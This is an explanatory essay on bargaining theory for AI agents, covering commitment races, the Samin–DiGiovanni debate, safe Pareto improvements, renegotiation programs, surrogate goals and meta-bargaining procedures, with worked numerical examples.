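The choice of decision theory doesn't break the symmetry either, because even an agent that follows causal decision theory has reason to commit to a fair demand when others will see the commitment in time. In DiGiovanni's view, agents gain from being the kind that others treat well after observing them, not from doing what would have influenced others if they had been watching.

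### Samin and DiGiovanni in 2026

In April 2026, the Center published a research agenda on making conflict less harmful for everyone involved. It describes a hypothetical case in which two AI systems are dividing a contested resource, and each can bind a successor to demand 60%. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

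Suppose two bargainers both get nothing if they conflict, but each can instead accept 40% for certain. If each believes the other is more than two thirds likely to accept 40%, each expects to get more on average by demanding 60%. If both then demand 60%, they both get nothing, even though neither has miscalculated.

Bargainers might add an escape clause that withdraws their demand if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one. But an opponent who expects this can make a high demand and wait for the clause to take effect. Each side therefore has a reason to leave the clause out, so both may again end up committed to incompatible demands.

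Samin commented that he expected smart agents following logical decision theories to solve this easily, without the Center's methods, and linked to his own post. DiGiovanni summarized the post as claiming that an opponent who best-responds to Samin's policy will split things fairly, and that one who doesn't will destroy only part of the value. Samin had also said that early commitments are no problem because it isn't rational to threaten someone who has this policy. DiGiovanni replied that Bob, the opponent, "might have thought ex ante that you would use some other policy." Here *ex ante* means when Bob chose, before he knew whom he would face.

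Samin and DiGiovanni are both right. Bob loses by threatening someone he knows to follow the rule, as Samin claims, but he may have had good reason to expect someone softer, as DiGiovanni claims. If Bob learns the rule by reading the code before he commits, Samin's claim is enough to answer the question. If he commits before he can read the code, or builds a successor that can't change its demand, the outcome depends on what he believed at the time.

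Samin answers that the responder shouldn't care what Bob expected. If she gave in to everyone who had guessed wrong about her, people would have a reason to guess carelessly. This explains why she should stick to her rule when she meets Bob's demand, but it doesn't stop Bob from making the demand if he thinks people like her are rare.

### Boulders and envoys

If agents yield to things that can't respond to incentives, others have a reason to appear unresponsive too. For example, a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, but an opponent who knows this might pretend to be as unresponsive as a boulder, or modify himself so that he really is.

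Samin tells these cases apart by their history. His driver swerves to avoid a natural boulder, but doesn't simply yield to one that someone created in the hope that she would swerve. It makes no difference whether its creator had her in mind or just expected some drivers to yield. Kokotajlo's consequentialists ignore historical facts like the boulder's origin.

An opponent can also send an envoy who has no power to negotiate. One commenter compared this to customer service staff whose main task is to refuse refunds and never pass complaints upward. The employee can't respond to the customer's policy, but the company that wrote the instructions can. Samin's supporters therefore focus on whoever sent the envoy and stands to gain. The same reasoning applies to someone who makes himself unable to respond during one negotiation and collects the profit afterward.

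This works if the driver can tell where the boulder came from. If she can't, she has to treat natural and artificial boulders alike. With Samin's payoffs, refusing to swerve 3% of the time is enough to make the disguise unprofitable. But she then crashes into 3% of natural boulders, which lowers her payoff by an average of about 3 for each one she meets. Each impostor she deters raises her payoff by 3, from −1 to a fair 2. She therefore gains from resisting only if would-be impostors know her policy and are at least about as common as natural boulders.

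In ordinary driving, the driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder. The problem becomes serious when deliberate commitments are common and hard to trace. Samin suggests using whatever other defenses are available, such as a tranquilizer gun against an opponent who may have turned himself into a charging animal. One of his defenders conceded that a much smarter opponent can probably deceive the driver about whether an obstacle is a deliberate commitment, but regarded this as a problem of deception that no decision theory can solve.

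### Which side has the better reason to hold firm?

Targets and threateners may not be in exactly symmetric positions. DiGiovanni points out that more agents accept fair demands than unfair ones, which makes fair demands safer. He adds that evolution tends to favor a preference for symmetric standards of fairness. Several possible targets of the same threatener might also cooperate, since each benefits when the others refuse. A threatener who expects to meet many such targets will get into damaging fights, and may even cause them to join forces against him.

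Outsiders can also deter unfair demands by punishing whoever makes them. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping for ransom is rare in most countries because governments punish it. Kokotajlo made this comparison in a later discussion. He was fairly optimistic that capable agents would handle such conflicts at least as well as people do, but the problem was still one of his main priorities.

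Other differences favor the threatener. He may lose little from a conflict that would ruin his target, or be out of reach of retaliation. Some agents may have values so extreme that they would rather risk a fight than settle for a fair share. Evidence that many people give in also makes threats more attractive. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, for example, and heroes in popular films regularly give in to threats.

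It is also unclear which agents would survive longer. An agent that goes straight because it expects others to swerve wins a lot when it is right, and may even maximize its average winnings, but it may be destroyed when it is wrong. An agent that adapts to every opponent avoids crashes but gradually loses its resources to those who exploit it.

Greater intelligence does not necessarily enable bargainers to coordinate. A program that is good enough at Go can reliably beat people, but it can't reliably beat a copy of itself, however good it becomes. Bargaining with an equally capable opponent may be more like playing against a copy. More capable agents find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more for themselves. They would still coordinate if their skill at cooperating grew faster than their skill at getting more for themselves, but nobody has shown that it does.

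### A rule without a theory

We can show by arithmetic alone that a proposer who maximizes his average payoff, and knows that the responder follows the reduced-probability rule, does best with a fair offer. But no policy is best against every opponent, because for any policy we can describe an opponent who gives 9 dollars to everyone who doesn't follow it and nothing to those who do. Such an opponent may be absurd, but ruling him out requires a belief about which opponents exist.

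A theory of rational choice might supply the missing step by showing that sensible agents would all adopt the rule, or at least expect each other to. No such theory exists yet. One reader asked Samin whether anyone could state logical decision theory precisely enough to derive his results, and another reader recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. In an earlier discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he had described properties a solution should have but didn't know how to derive them from first principles.

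One argument for expecting a solution is an analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything about each other would have to defect. He recommends the same suspicion toward the idea that whoever commits first in the ultimatum game gets 9 dollars. DiGiovanni considers the analogy weak because players in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma want the same cooperative outcome, while those in the ultimatum game want different ones.

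Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and believes that others got stuck at about the same point. He thinks the correct theory might not eliminate the race to commit first. Rational agents might try to win it as cleverly as they can, or combine racing with trade and cooperation.

Kokotajlo suggested that no simple formula may do well here, and that an agent could instead start with one modest commitment. Until it had found and adopted a strategy with good properties, it would study bargaining in general but not think about what particular opponents might commit to. This would let it learn a lot without letting those opponents influence its choice. But it would still have to decide when to stop studying, and an opponent who stopped sooner might already have locked in a demand for 60%.

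## Reducing the cost of conflict without agreeing on fairness

Two bargainers with incompatible demands can limit the damage if they plan for a clash beforehand. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would. On average, each country gets as much land as it would from fighting, and both avoid the losses from fighting. They have to agree on the odds of victory, but not on who deserves the territory.

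Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied such arrangements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). The paper considers people who send representatives to play a game and can't predict how they will play. The people can agree to change their representatives' instructions, for example by ruling out some strategies or assigning different goals. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

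Each of the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and ROSE solutions specifies a deal, and a bargainer who prefers another solution may lose by accepting that deal. A safe Pareto improvement leaves both sides' demands unchanged and makes disagreement less harmful to them. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) argues that raising demands would make conflict more likely and lowering them would make an agent easier to exploit, and that keeping them fixed avoids both problems. The drawback is that an unfair demand that would have succeeded without the improvement still succeeds with it.

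### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues apply this idea to programs that read each other's code. Each player starts with the program it would otherwise have submitted, its default program, and puts it inside a renegotiation program:

```
read the other side's program
if it is also a renegotiation program:
    outcome = result of my default program against their default program
    if my replacement for this outcome is the same as theirs:
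        do my part of the replacement
    else:
        do my part of the outcome
else:
    run my default program against theirs
```

A replacement must be at least as good for both sides as the outcome it replaces.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the paper, and its forum version gives an example. Two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, must divide a territory worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50 on average, for payoffs of (−50, −50). Suppose Aliceland's default program demands 60, Bobbesia's demands 50, and neither program will accept less.

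1. Each program reads the other and finds that it also renegotiates.
2. Each works out what the default programs would do. The demands add up to 110, so the result is war.
3. Each looks up its replacement for war. Suppose both programs propose leaving the territory empty, which gives each nation 0.
4. The replacements match, so the nations leave the territory empty.

If both nations had demanded 50, the programs would have split the territory equally, because no replacement would have been better for both nations. If Bobbesia's program did not renegotiate, Aliceland's would run its default and the nations would go to war.

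Aliceland seems to lose nothing by renegotiating. If the default programs reach an efficient deal, renegotiation changes nothing. If they clash, Aliceland gets the same result or a better one. This assumes that Bobbesia's program treats a renegotiation program no worse than it would treat the default program inside it. A program that demanded 90 from anyone willing to renegotiate would violate this assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such punishment implausible, because the punished program behaves toward the punisher just as its default would.

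### Which replacement?

The nations may still disagree about the replacement. Aliceland might want a lottery based on the odds of victory, while Bobbesia wants a fair coin toss. Both prefer either lottery to war, but the replacements don't match, so they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it resembles the nations' original disagreement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program list many acceptable replacements. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the default outcome stands. The players must use the same selection rule, but the paper argues that they have no reason to disagree about which one, because each can adjust its list to make up for a rule that favors the other side.

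A nation that concedes everything gets 0, and the other takes the whole territory. Aliceland can therefore safely add to its list every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland at least 0, because none of them gives Bobbesia more than it would get by conceding everything. Bobbesia likewise adds every outcome that gives Aliceland exactly 0 and itself at least 0. The only outcome they both add is (0, 0), so the nations can avoid war without having agreed on a replacement in advance.

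A program has to tailor its list to the other side's program. If Aliceland always listed (0, 0), the selection rule might choose it even when Bobbesia would have accepted something better for Aliceland. Aliceland therefore first works out which outcome the programs would reach without the additions, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for both sides.

In general, each player has a Pareto-optimal outcome it likes least. DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term Pareto meet minimum for the pair of payoffs that the players get from their respective least-liked outcomes. We can call it the surrender point, because each player gets what it would have gotten by conceding everything. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that together guarantee each player at least its surrender-point payoff.

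The table applies this definition to games from earlier sections. The players can reach every surrender point listed, in some cases by using a lottery.

| Game | Payoffs if bargaining fails | Surrender point |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing 10 dollars | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The same, but Ben can use only 5 dollars | (0, 0) | Ann 5, Ben 0 |
| Choosing a concert | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Scheduling a meeting | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
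| Samin's version of Chicken | (−100, −100) | (−1, −1) |
| Aliceland and Bobbesia | (−50, −50) | (0, 0) |

The guarantee is valuable in Chicken, where a crash is far worse than swerving. It adds nothing when two people divide 10 dollars that both want, because each would get the same from a refusal as from surrendering. Bargainers in such a game therefore don't recover the value they lose by resisting unfair offers, unless their lists happen to overlap at a better outcome.

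### Why not promise more?

Aliceland and Bobbesia could do much better than (0, 0), for example by splitting the territory. But suppose Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will probably accept any replacement better than war, even one that gives Aliceland everything. If Aliceland also lists an equal split, the selection rule might choose it, and Aliceland would get 50 instead of 100. So Aliceland may prefer to list only outcomes that leave Bobbesia with 0. If Bobbesia believes the same about Aliceland, they end up at (0, 0).

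More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe beliefs under which both sides improve the outcome in every round and still finish only slightly above the surrender point. Each side makes tiny concessions because it expects the other to make a large one at the end.

Yudkowsky's and Armstrong's 2013 proposals can lead to the same point, for example when two bargainers each claim the whole pie. The 2024 result adds an argument that each player would choose to take part even without a prior agreement on a joint procedure.

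### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The players can read each other's programs and recognize a renegotiation program.
- They know all the payoffs.
- They commit independently, so neither expects its choice to influence the other's.
- Each is certain that adding the surrender-level outcomes to its own list won't make the other side's program respond less favorably.
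- A player who expects to do equally well either way chooses the longer list.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the current choice, the selection rule's new choice is also at least as good for both.

The players don't need accurate beliefs about how much the other side will demand. Each may be badly wrong, as in the example where each nation expects the other to give in.

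The assumption about the other side's response rested on the argument that Bobbesia gains nothing by punishing Aliceland for a longer list. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, objected that Bobbesia may have a reason to offer less. If Aliceland's program will accept (0, 0) whatever happens, Bobbesia can insist on getting the entire territory and risk only a payoff of 0 instead of −50. An *Update for readers* on the forum version called the original argument "pretty questionable" in light of this objection. It sketched a repair in which Aliceland adds the outcomes only if Bobbesia's program doesn't become tougher in response, but expressed little confidence that this would work.

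The 2026 agenda still lists this as unfinished work. According to DiGiovanni, the paper's algorithm needs revision because its unconditional fallback encourages exploitation. He also reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to require simultaneous commitments, though this needs more careful checking. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but players facing the published algorithm may have good reason to doubt one of those assumptions.

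### Does a cheaper conflict encourage larger demands?

Resistance deters unfair demands by lowering the expected payoff of making them, so making conflict less harmful can weaken the deterrent. Samin's driver refuses to swerve 3% of the time, which is enough to deter an opponent who would lose 100 in a crash. If both drivers' programs replace a crash with an outcome worth −1 to each driver, an opponent who always goes straight expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 1 = 4.82, far more than the fair payoff of 2.

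She can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. With a disagreement payoff of −1 instead of −100, the formula for reduced-probability acceptance has her swerve just under half the time. Refusing more often doesn't lower her payoff, because she gets −1 whether she swerves or refuses. She might even refuse every time. But if she does so only against opponents who renegotiate, a committed opponent does better to leave renegotiation out of his program, because he then faces her old rule and expects 1.85 instead of −1.

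Bargainers will therefore want some assurance that renegotiating doesn't lead the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni's agenda describes two possible conditions:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before choosing them, that the other side would not take part.

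Participation independence rules out a bargainer raising its demand after seeing that the other side will renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence also rules out raising it when the bargainer only expects the other side to renegotiate.

Suppose Aliceland must demand either 50 or 60. It knows Bobbesia will agree to an equal split, and thinks there is an 85% chance that Bobbesia would also accept 40. If a clash means war, demanding 60 is worth 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 50 = 43.5 on average, so Aliceland demands 50. If a clash means (0, 0), demanding 60 is worth 0.85 × 60 = 51 on average, so Aliceland demands 60.

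Suppose Bobbesia in fact insists on 50. Once Aliceland has demanded 60, Bobbesia is better off renegotiating, since it gets 0 instead of −50. But if renegotiation had not been possible, Aliceland would have demanded 50 and Bobbesia would have gotten 50. A safe Pareto improvement helps both sides for any given pair of original strategies, but it can leave one side worse off if the prospect of a less damaging conflict changes those strategies.

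Aliceland's program satisfies participation independence, because it demands 60 whether or not Bobbesia's program renegotiates. It violates foreknowledge independence, because Aliceland would have demanded only 50 if it had known that Bobbesia wouldn't renegotiate. If Bobbesia's program turns out not to renegotiate, the higher demand leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

The renegotiation program above satisfies participation independence because it takes each side's demands from the default programs. DiGiovanni states that when commitments are simultaneous, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer taking part. Those results don't establish foreknowledge independence, and the example shows that it can fail. DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, though he says some researchers consider it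 important. Its main advantage is that an agent that satisfies it is no more likely than before to end up in conflict if the other side refuses to take part.

The danger is greatest when one side's surrender payoff is high. If Ben can use only 5 of the 10 dollars, the surrender point gives Ann 5 and Ben nothing. Ann can then reject Ben's equal split and demand all 10 dollars without risking the 5 he offered her. Ben has no direct reason to accept this arrangement, because he gets nothing from a clash with or without it. The theorem applies to him only because it assumes that indifferent players choose the longer list.

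### Giving threats a harmless target

Surrogate goals are another way to make conflict less harmful. An agent adopts one by starting to care about something it did not value before, hoping that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

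Suppose Ben again threatens to build a wall that would cost him 2 dollars and Ann 30, unless she pays him 8. Ann lets an artificial agent negotiate for her, and designs it to dislike a purple flag on Ben's lawn slightly more than the wall. The flag doesn't bother Ann, and it costs Ben just under 2 dollars, so he now prefers to threaten her with it. If the agent concedes just under 20% of the time, as Ann would have, and Ben always carries out his threat when it refuses, Ann's expected loss falls from about 25.60 dollars to about 1.60.

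The flag has to cost Ben about as much as the wall. If it cost him nothing, he would gain about 1.60 on average from threatening an agent that conceded this often. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) makes the more general point that a surrogate goal weakens the target's bargaining position if the threatener would rather carry out the new threat than the old one. Baumann warns in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, which would make it hard for Ann to choose a suitable flag.

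Ann can adopt a surrogate goal on her own, whereas renegotiation requires matching programs. A surrogate goal may also be easier to verify, since Ben may only have to check what her agent cares about, not how it would have bargained in other circumstances. But if Ann sets her agent's demands after deciding to give it the surrogate goal, she may make them too high because she no longer fears the wall. An agent that adopts the goal before setting its own demands has something to lose if negotiation fails.

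Oesterheld has identified a "justification gap" in the case for such schemes. Showing that a scheme improves on a default strategy doesn't explain why the parties would consider only those two options. Ann's agent may do better with the surrogate goal than with its default strategy, but that doesn't show she should choose the surrogate goal, because she could also have programmed the agent never to give in, or to make threats of its own. Ben could similarly program himself to ignore the flag and keep threatening her with the wall.

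DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by comparing renegotiation with every program a player might choose. Whichever program Ann likes best, she can use it as the default inside a renegotiation program and expect to do at least as well. This assumes that nobody punishes her for doing so.

### Promises that others can check afterward

Renegotiation programs have to read each other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead study commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. They consider three kinds:

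- **Disarmament:** players promise not to use certain actions.
- **Token games:** players announce moves in a game that has no consequences of its own, having promised to act in the real game according to the result.
- **Default-conditional commitments:** players credibly reveal how they would have played and promise to act on that information.

To show that such a promise is safe, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume, among other things, that players treat two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. Suppose two nations are certain to fight, the harm from fighting doesn't depend on their tactics, and their only choice is which tactics to use. They could instead announce their tactics and divide the territory according to the resulting odds of victory. Each nation's payoff would rise by the same amount whatever tactics they chose, so they would have the same reasons as before to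 choose each tactic.

The method doesn't work for Chicken if the new game must have exactly the same structure. When one driver swerves, the payoffs are (5, −1) or (−1, 5), and neither outcome can be made better for one driver without making it worse for the other, so a safe improvement must leave both unchanged. Two games have the same structure only if each player's payoffs in one are a rescaled or shifted version of their payoffs in the other. If the payoffs of 5 and −1 stay fixed, the crash payoff must therefore stay at −100.

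Finding out whether a suitable promise exists can also be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient algorithms for some cases and prove that others are NP-hard, so no known method solves all large examples quickly. In a March 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation seminar, *Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg presented geometric conditions for when such improvements exist and ongoing work on extending them to more games.

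### Testing current AI models

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone.

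The Center also plans to test whether current models make mistakes such as recommending irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, overlooking a safe Pareto improvement that would clearly help, or misjudging the other side's incentives. It plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings.

This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models make commitments that unwisely block safe Pareto improvements, and says "very limited capacity" is holding the project back. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) offers a guide to next steps and only a "rough sense" of which answers are clear mistakes.

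The agenda reports that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material. DiGiovanni calls this evidence anecdotal, and it does not cover models released since April 2026. He also warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is uncertain how much researchers can learn about future models from today's. If the tests are less informative than he hopes, the Center plans to work more on theory and on preparing AI systems to help with the research.

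## Could bargainers come to share a rule?

Bargainers who use the same standard of fairness make compatible demands, so they lose nothing to resistance. Nobody can impose a standard on agents that different people build independently, so a shared standard would have to spread because each agent does better by adopting it.

### Claiming too much and claiming too little

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky argues that penalties for unfairness would have this effect. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, an agent does worse if it adopts an idea of fairness that favors itself more. Against opponents who might exploit it, an agent does worse on average if its idea of fairness is looser. He concludes that everyone has an incentive to follow the "Galactic Schelling Point". (A Schelling point, or focal point, is an outcome people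 expect each other to choose because it stands out.)

Suppose A and B are dividing a pie of size 1, B claims half, and each caps the other's payoff with a penalty slope of 0.1. A gets 0.5 by claiming 0.5, but only 0.489 by claiming 0.6. If A claims 0.4, a tenth of the pie is unclaimed. A might still get some of it from an opponent who always claims half, but an opponent who reads A's code and adjusts will claim 0.6.

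A smaller claim helps A against opponents who sincerely want too much. Against someone who always claims 0.6, A gets 0.4 by claiming 0.4 and 0.389 by claiming 0.5. Claiming 0.4 therefore gains A 0.011 against each stubborn opponent but loses 0.1 against each opportunist, so A comes out ahead only if stubborn opponents outnumber opportunists by more than nine to one.

These incentives keep A at an equal split as long as B claims half. But if everyone in B's position claims 0.7, A does best by claiming 0.3, for the same reasons. Caps with penalties stabilize whatever division the bargainers already expect, however lopsided, so something else has to make one division stand out.

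### How many pushovers make greed pay?

In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky wrote that the penalty has to be steep enough to keep a few exploitable agents from tempting others to ask for more. He gave no formula, but one follows from the reduced-probability rule.

Suppose a share *q* of responders accept anything, and the rest use the rule with penalty slope *k*. A proposer whose fair payoff is *F* considers demanding *D* instead. He gains *D* − *F* from each pushover and loses *k*(*D* − *F*) on average against everyone else. The demand pays if

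*q*(*D* − *F*) > (1 − *q*) × *k*(*D* − *F*)

which simplifies to

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *k*

At a slope of 0.1, the demand pays if more than one responder in 11, or about 9%, is a pushover. With caps on both sides, the threshold is 10%. With a steeper slope, it takes more pushovers to make the demand pay, but the responder loses more whenever she meets an unfair offer. The table shows both effects for 10 dollars and a fair point of 5–5.

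| Penalty slope | Unfair demands pay if pushovers exceed | Responder expects from an offer of 4 | Responder expects from an offer of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.27 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 3.17 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.67 | 0.11 |

The size of the demand cancels out of the condition, so below the threshold a proposer does best with a fair offer, and above it by demanding everything. A penalty that grows faster than the demand would make this change gradual. If the penalty were 10 cents times the square of the excess in dollars, a proposer would ask for about 26 cents too much when 5% of responders were pushovers, and $1.25 too much when 20% were. But small excesses would go almost unpunished, so even a few pushovers would lead to slightly unfair demands.

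Whether pushovers die out depends on whether proposers can tell responders apart. If they can't, and they make fair offers to everyone, a pushover gets 5 dollars like anyone else. If they can't, and they demand 9 dollars from everyone, a pushover gets 1 dollar, while a responder with a slope of 0.1 averages only 51 cents. Pushovers therefore benefit from other people's resistance without losing money by rejecting unfair offers themselves.

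Proposers who can read a responder's policy reverse this advantage, because they offer pushovers next to nothing and everyone else 5 dollars. If the remaining proposers all demand 9 dollars, resisting does better as long as more than about 9% of proposers can read the policy. A reputation can have the same effect as readable code. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an evolutionary model from 2000 in which fairness can evolve if proposers know which deals a responder accepted in the past.

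Artificial agents may include many pushovers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares how people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities and maximize their expected gains) trade under identical conditions. The Bayesian agents often rejected offers, people made concessions motivated by fairness norms, and the language models accepted most offers. An agent might accept most offers because most of them are good, so this result doesn't measure *q*. But even a modest tendency to agree would be enough to push *q* above 9%.

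### Does one division stand out?

Bargainers can usually come to share a rule in symmetric games. Stastny and colleagues give a symmetric version of their concert game, with payoffs of (3, 2) if both players choose Bach and (2, 3) if both choose Stravinsky. A fair coin toss between the two outcomes gives each player 2.5 on average. It also achieves the largest possible total payoff, and every principle that treats the players impartially recommends it. Two strangers could reasonably expect each other to think of it.

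Some asymmetric problems also have an obvious answer, such as splitting the gain from the widget sale equally. But when Ben can use only 5 of the 10 dollars, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and ROSE solutions give Ann 5, 6.67 and 7.50 dollars respectively. Splitting the cash equally may stand out to Ben because it is simple. Ann may find it just as natural for each of them to get the same fraction of what they could use.

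Incentives might single out a division where salience doesn't. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, describes a game in which two players divide a pie and greater toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. The only equilibrium is a 50–50 split, because a player who expects the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and less reason to be tough. Caps, by contrast, allow many equilibria because an agent takes no risk by claiming everything the other side leaves.

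However, the game gives a smaller share to a more risk-averse player, who could reasonably ask why it is fair to receive less for being cautious.

*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies societies whose members can sometimes impose an outcome that violates the prevailing norm, but incur a cost when they do. Tatur looks for the outcomes that such a society can most easily sustain as a norm everyone wants to follow. Depending on what he assumes about the available technology, he finds the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. Agents from different societies could therefore start bargaining with different norms, each of which worked well in its own society.

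### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

If no division stands out, the bargainers could try to negotiate about the standard itself. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit the economist Eric van Damme with the first model of bargainers who have different notions of fairness. In the model of van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, each player names a bargaining solution instead of an amount:

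1. Each player demands the payoff that their own solution assigns to them.
2. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every deal that gives someone more than they demanded.
3. They apply their solutions to the remaining deals, which gives new demands, and repeat.

The players can only name solutions that waste nothing, treat symmetric problems symmetrically and don't depend on the units of utility. A solution must also meet a condition on how shares respond to the players' attitudes to risk.

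Suppose Ann names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben names the Nash solution. Ann first demands 6.67 dollars and Ben demands 5. They discard all deals that give Ann more than 6.67. Her best payoff is now lower, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her less in the next round. The Nash solution still gives Ben 5 dollars, because removing deals it didn't select doesn't change it.

| Round | Ann demands | Ben demands | Overlap |
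|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 5.71 | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.16 | 5.00 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5.08 | 5.00 | 0.08 |

Ann's demand approaches 5 dollars, and Ben's never changes. Even if the rules allowed her to name the ROSE point, she would do no better, because her demands would start at 7.50 dollars and fall to 6.25, 5.63 and so on, toward the same limit.

Either player can secure the Nash payoff by naming the Nash solution, whatever the other player names. If both name it, neither can gain by switching, because no deal gives one player more than the Nash payoff without giving the other less. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that the Nash solution is the only permitted solution that forms an equilibrium in every bargaining problem when both players name it.

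Ann has good reason to reject this result, because van Damme's procedure assumes what she and Ben disagree about. She already disputed the requirement that removing unchosen deals should change nothing. The procedure works by removing deals, so it favors Ben's solution, which satisfies that requirement.

Later work confirms that the procedure affects which solution wins. The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal in van Damme's sense. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes this result and repairs some defects of Chun's procedure, including that it can waste value, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still wins. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies Chun's procedure differently, so that only the egalitarian solution, which equalizes the players'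 gains, is an equilibrium in every game.

Van Damme's procedure can also waste value. If Ann named the Nash solution and Ben named the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ann would demand 5 dollars and Ben 3.33, leaving 1.67 unclaimed. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) proposes a version that avoids such waste and still favors the Nash solution.

Another objection to van Damme's result is that it restricts which solutions the players may name. Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) gives a procedure that accepts every bargaining solution and any number of players, and also supports the Nash solution. But a bargainer who dislikes the Nash solution can still ask why they should use this procedure.

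### Raising the floor instead of lowering the ceiling

Van Damme's players get closer to agreement by giving up their highest demands. Players could instead agree step by step on the minimum each will get. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) propose such a method, the Minimal Agreement Procedure, for players who name different solutions. Each round improves the disagreement point, which approaches the Pareto frontier.

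Suppose, for example, that the new disagreement point gives each player the smaller of the two amounts that the named solutions assign them. Ann's solution gives (6.67, 3.33) and Ben's gives (5, 5), so Ann secures 5 dollars and Ben secures 3.33, leaving 1.67 dollars to divide. Both solutions now recommend splitting the remainder equally, so Ann ends up with 5.83 dollars and Ben with 4.17.

This version rewards players for naming more extreme standards. If Ann names the ROSE point, which gives her $7.50 and Ben $2.50, she ends up with $6.25 instead of $5.83. If she could name a "solution" that always gives her everything, her minimum payoff would rise from $5 to $7.50 to $8.75 and so on, and Ben would end up with nothing. The procedure therefore needs a rule about which solutions are acceptable, and the players could disagree about that too.

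They could also disagree about which procedure to use. Suppose Ann proposes the floor-raising version, which gives her 5.83 dollars, and Ben proposes van Damme's, which gives him 5. Their claims now overlap by 83 cents instead of 1.67 dollars, so arguing about procedures has halved the amount in dispute. But Ann could propose Chun's procedure instead. If it leads them to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, she gets 6.67 dollars, and the overlap is 1.67 dollars again.

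### Another round over ROSE points

Players who agree on the ROSE solution may still disagree about which ROSE point to choose. When a reader asked about this, Diffractor suggested treating the choice as a new bargaining problem and finding its ROSE points. If that problem also has several, the players hold another round. Diffractor later added that the game theorist John Harsanyi had suggested a similar second round for choosing among several CoCo equilibria.

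Each round should raise the disagreement point, because even a player's least favorite ROSE point is much better than no deal. In the earlier example, with ROSE points at (9, 5), (7, 7) and (5, 9) and a disagreement point of (0, 0), each player gets at least 5 at any ROSE point. If the players make (5, 5) their new disagreement point, neither can ask for more than 9, and (7, 7) is the only ROSE point left.

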